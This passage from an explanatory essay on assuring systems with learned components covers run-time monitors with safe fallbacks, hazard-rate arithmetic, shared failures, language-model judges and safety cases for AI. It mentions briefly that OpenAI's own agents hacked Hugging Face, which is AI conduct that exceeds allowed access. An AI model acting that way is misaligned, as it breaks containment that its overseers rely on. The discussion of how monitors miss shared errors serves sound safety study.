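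A developer might also have managed without the vote by using only OpenAI's Codex, one of the five agent systems, since none of its accepted programs failed on any of the million inputs. Nobody could have known that in advance. The experiment covers only one problem, and its specification has been public for decades and may have been in the models' training data.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes measuring the benefit of redundancy by "redundancy effectiveness", the improvement from voting divided by the improvement that independent failures would have given. This helps in deciding whether extra versions are worth adding, but a system can score high and still fall far short of the safety that independent failures would give. In the earlier example of two programs that each fail on 10⁻³ of demands, both failed on 10⁻⁴, compared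 with 10⁻⁶ under independence. The same ratio for that pair is (10⁻³ − 10⁻⁴)/(10⁻³ − 10⁻⁶), or about 90 per cent, even though the pair fails a hundred times as often as it would if the failures were independent.

### A monitor with a safe fallback

The second channel can do a simpler job than the learned component. Driving a car through traffic is difficult, but checking whether it can still stop before an obstacle takes little arithmetic if the car has reliable measurements. A run-time monitor that does only this check may be simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly, which would make it a candidate for what Littlewood and Rushby call a possibly perfect channel.

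The classic version of this idea is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. As *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it, an uncertified advanced controller runs the plant under normal conditions, while a simpler, certified controller can keep the plant inside a defined region of safe operation. A monitor switches to the simpler controller before the advanced one can take the plant out of that region.

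In aviation, the general name for such designs is run-time assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an industry standard for it, ASTM F3269-17, which concerns unmanned aircraft with functions too complex to certify in the usual way. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up. The system does not have to diagnose why the aircraft is heading for the ground, so it also covers causes its designers never considered.

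The monitor's work has four stages: sensing, checking, switching and recovery. Suppose a learned controller drives a car at 14 metres per second, or about 50 kilometres an hour. A radar that the controller does not use measures the distance to the nearest obstacle. The brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second. (All these figures are illustrative.) If v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration, the car needs a stopping distance of

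d = vt + v²/2a = 2.8 + 14 = 16.8 metres

The safe set contains every combination of speed and distance that leaves the car room to stop. If the monitor checks only whether the car is in the safe set now, it may be too late to stop by the next check. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) describes the usual rule, in which the monitor predicts the state one time step ahead, assuming the controller's command takes effect. If the predicted state is in the safe set, the command goes through. Otherwise, the fallback command replaces it.

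The car travels 1.4 metres between checks, which run ten times a second. The table shows it approaching a stationary obstacle while the controller keeps commanding a constant speed.

| Distance now | Predicted distance at the next check | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.9 m | 18.5 m | 16.8 m | Command goes through |
| 18.5 m | 17.1 m | 16.8 m | Command goes through |
| 17.1 m | 15.7 m | 16.8 m | Brakes replace the command |

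The car stops 0.3 metres from the obstacle whatever the reason the controller failed to slow down, but this result depends on how hard the car can brake. On a wet road that halves the deceleration, the monitor would begin braking at the same point, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 35 kilometres an hour. The designers can always assume a wet road, which would make the monitor brake too early on dry days, or add a reliable way to measure tyre grip.

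The monitor needs a separate rule for handing back control. If it did so as soon as the car was barely inside the safe set, control could switch back and forth several times a second. Designers can prevent this by requiring a wider margin for the return than for the takeover, for example a clear distance of 25 metres.

For an aircraft or a chemical plant, the safe set may be a complicated shape with many dimensions. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a trade-off between how much computing time a check takes and how cautious it is. One common shortcut is to fit a fixed ellipsoid inside the true set. Checking whether a state is inside an ellipsoid is very fast, but some safe states lie outside it, so the fallback takes over more often than necessary.

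The fallback doesn't always need certification in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes an alternative in which the computer repeatedly calculates the path the system would follow if the fallback took over now. It keeps the most recent path that was entirely safe and can return to it at any moment. This replaces a proof about every possible state with a calculation about the current one, so the simulation must be accurate and fast enough.

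### How much a monitor reduces the hazard rate

Suppose a learned controller gives an unsafe command 0.01 times an hour, or once every 100 hours, and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of these. The hazard then arises at a rate of

0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ per hour

or once in 100,000 hours. The figures are invented, but the form of the calculation is general.

The miss rate has to apply to the unsafe commands that this controller actually gives. Suppose the controller and the monitor use the same camera, and in one in ten of the cases in which the controller gives an unsafe command, the camera has failed to pick up the person in the road. The monitor cannot respond to those cases, however good its logic is. If s is the share of unsafe commands that come with a shared sensing failure, and m is the monitor's miss rate on the rest, the hazard rate is

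0.01 × (s + (1 − s) × m) = 0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 10⁻³ per hour

The shared camera makes the hazard a hundred times more frequent. The next table shows how much improving the logic helps at different levels of sharing.

| Share of unsafe commands with a shared sensing failure | Hazards per hour if the logic misses 1 in 1,000 | Hazards per hour if the logic misses 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
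| None | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in 100 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 in 10 | 1 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻³ |

In the bottom row, making the logic a hundred times better has almost no effect. The shared camera limits the system just as the shared program limited the four-division trip system, so a second sensor would help more than a better monitor.

The fallback can also fail. If it fails one in every 100 times the monitor triggers it, it adds about 10⁻⁴ hazards an hour, ten times as many as a monitor with its own sensor lets through.

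Engineers also need evidence for the monitor's miss rate. By the zero-failure formula, they need about 3,000 unsafe commands without a miss to support a limit of one in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence. At one every 100 hours, the controller would take 300,000 hours to produce them, as long as testing the whole car for a hazard rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour. The monitor saves time only because engineers can examine it separately, by proving that its logic is correct or by feeding it thousands of unsafe commands on a test rig. The commands on the rig need to resemble those in service.

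A retrained controller may give unsafe commands more often, and these may be of a kind the monitor is more likely to miss, so the monitor's old miss rate may no longer hold. If engineers have instead proved that the monitor stops every command that would take the car out of the safe set, the proof still holds after retraining, as long as its assumptions about the sensors and brakes are true.

False alarms limit how cautious the monitor can be. At ten checks a second, it makes 36,000 an hour, so even one false alarm per million checks causes unnecessary braking about once every 28 hours. That is more than three times as often as the controller gives an unsafe command. If sudden braking can cause a crash, the designers have to count that hazard as well.

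### A reactor, a car and a general-purpose assistant

A monitor can support this kind of bound only if safety can be judged from the learned component's output and an independent measurement, a safe fallback exists, and there is time to reach it.

| Condition | Reactor | Car | General-purpose assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety can be checked independently | Yes, from pressure, temperature and similar readings | Partly, because the monitor has to detect people and vehicles | Only for some actions |
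| A safe fallback exists | Yes, if cooling continues after shutdown | Usually, but stopping can be dangerous on a motorway | Often, by refusing or asking a person |
| There is time to reach it | Usually seconds to minutes | Sometimes about a second | Yes for actions that can wait, but nobody can recall an answer once someone has read it |

A reactor comes closest to meeting all three. If a plant let a learned controller adjust the reactor's power, the conventional trip system could act as its monitor without needing a model of the controller's strategy. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar layered arrangement that nuclear plants already have. The ordinary control system keeps the reactor near its normal state, a limitation system steps in if it moves too far from that state, and a protection system shuts it down if that fails. But a shut-down reactor still produces heat, so shutdown is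 a safe fallback only if other equipment removes it.

Bloomfield and Rushby use a geofence, which keeps a vehicle inside a set area, as a favourable example for autonomous vehicles. A drone's monitor can check the boundary using the drone's position and speed, neither of which requires a trained model. If the drone is about to cross the boundary, the monitor can make it turn back or land.

Avoiding people is harder. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that perception is difficult without AI, so the monitor may need a trained model too. Radar can measure the distance to an object without one, but a monitor that brakes for every object the radar detects will also brake for a metal sign above the road. If the monitor uses a trained detector to distinguish people from signs, how often both detectors miss a person depends on how much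 their errors overlap. The experiments on language models suggest that engineers should measure that overlap rather than assume it is small.

Whether an independent monitor can check a general-purpose assistant depends on the task. If the assistant writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, an ordinary program can check every step. If it can act only through a gateway, the gateway can refuse payments above a fixed amount or hold a request to delete files until a person approves it. These checks don't require judging the assistant's reasons, and a short delay usually does no harm.

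Other tasks have no such check. Whether medical advice is harmful depends on the patient, and a research plan can contain a serious mistake that only an expert would notice. Bloomfield and Rushby say that correctness in such tasks is hard to specify and to check. The system can also cause harm by doing exactly what the user asked, if the user wants to write malicious software. In that case nothing has failed, and the monitor would need to judge the purpose of a request from its wording.

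Developers can use another language model as the monitor, but the two models may make the same errors. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers to grade other models. Each grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Some grading models greatly overrated models from their own company.

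Suppose, as an invented figure, that the judge is wrong on half of the questions that the other model gets wrong. If the two give the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time when both are wrong, the average on Helm, the judge accepts 30 per cent of the other model's wrong answers. That is 300 times the miss rate of one in 1,000 in the car example. Judging exam answers may be harder than checking whether a program is about to delete a database, so a monitor with a narrow job could do much better. Developers would have to show this by testing the monitor on that job.

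### Assuring the system or assuring the model

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers should aim for the safe use of AI instead of trying to make the AI itself safe. Their reasoning is that assurance requires knowing how a component works and how it can fail, and nobody knows this about a large trained model. Testing alone cannot fill the gap. They therefore treat the model as an untrusted part and put the evidence into the system around it, through external monitors, diverse channels and barriers that keep one failure from spreading. They call the alignment of opaque models "an intractable problem". (Alignment means making a model reliably behave as people intend.)

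They present this as a matter of degree. In a self-driving car, conventional engineering surrounds the learned parts, and external checks can provide much of the protection. A product that is little more than a language model with an interface has less conventional engineering to rely on, and they accept that checking the model will probably involve more AI. They want those checkers to differ from the systems they monitor and to be demonstrably more reliable. They also consider artificial general intelligence remote, but the case for external checks does not depend on that forecast.

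The requirement for a more reliable checker is the part of the argument most open to challenge. If an assistant designs experiments, only a checker that understands experiments can tell a good design from a dangerous one. If that checker is a trained model, it needs assurance too, so the problem of trusting a model moves from the assistant to the checker. On the opposing view, developers of open-ended systems therefore cannot avoid asking whether the model itself is trustworthy. Bloomfield and Rushby could reply that checking is often easier than doing, and that a checker with one narrow job is easier to test. This reply is convincing for checks on deleting files or sending money, but much less so for judging the long-term effects of a research plan.

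OpenAI relies on both kinds of assurance. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it says that during research it depends heavily on isolating its models and restricting their access, because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. As people use a model more widely, it places more weight on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. After its own agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it should not depend on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. This is evidence against relying on a single external barrier, and Bloomfield and Rushby likewise recommend several layers of defence.

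A safety case, the kind of structured argument Mylius proposes for AI agents, can combine the two kinds of evidence. OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

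The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for alignment training, containment and monitoring. They apply only to reinforcement learning, not to models already in use. They recommend live monitoring that can alert a person and automatically pause a run before it causes harm. Monitoring is easier to rely on in training than in public use because the developer controls the model's surroundings and has a fallback in pausing the run, which delays training but rarely endangers anyone. The monitor still has to recognise a harmful action early enough to prevent it.

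Critics doubt that safety engineering methods transfer so easily. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) points out that assurance normally begins by defining the system's boundary and the conditions in which people will use it, and that it concentrates on intended use. Long argues that applying these steps to a highly capable AI system soon raises unsolved scientific questions.

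Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Westover expects auditors to approve weak arguments because of strong pressure to continue development. The objection is strongest when the case depends on the model's own behaviour across tasks that nobody can list. If a model can only adjust a reactor's power, and a conventional trip system with its own sensors can shut the reactor down, most of the case concerns the trip system. Developers have no comparable system if the same model can write and run programs on the internet.
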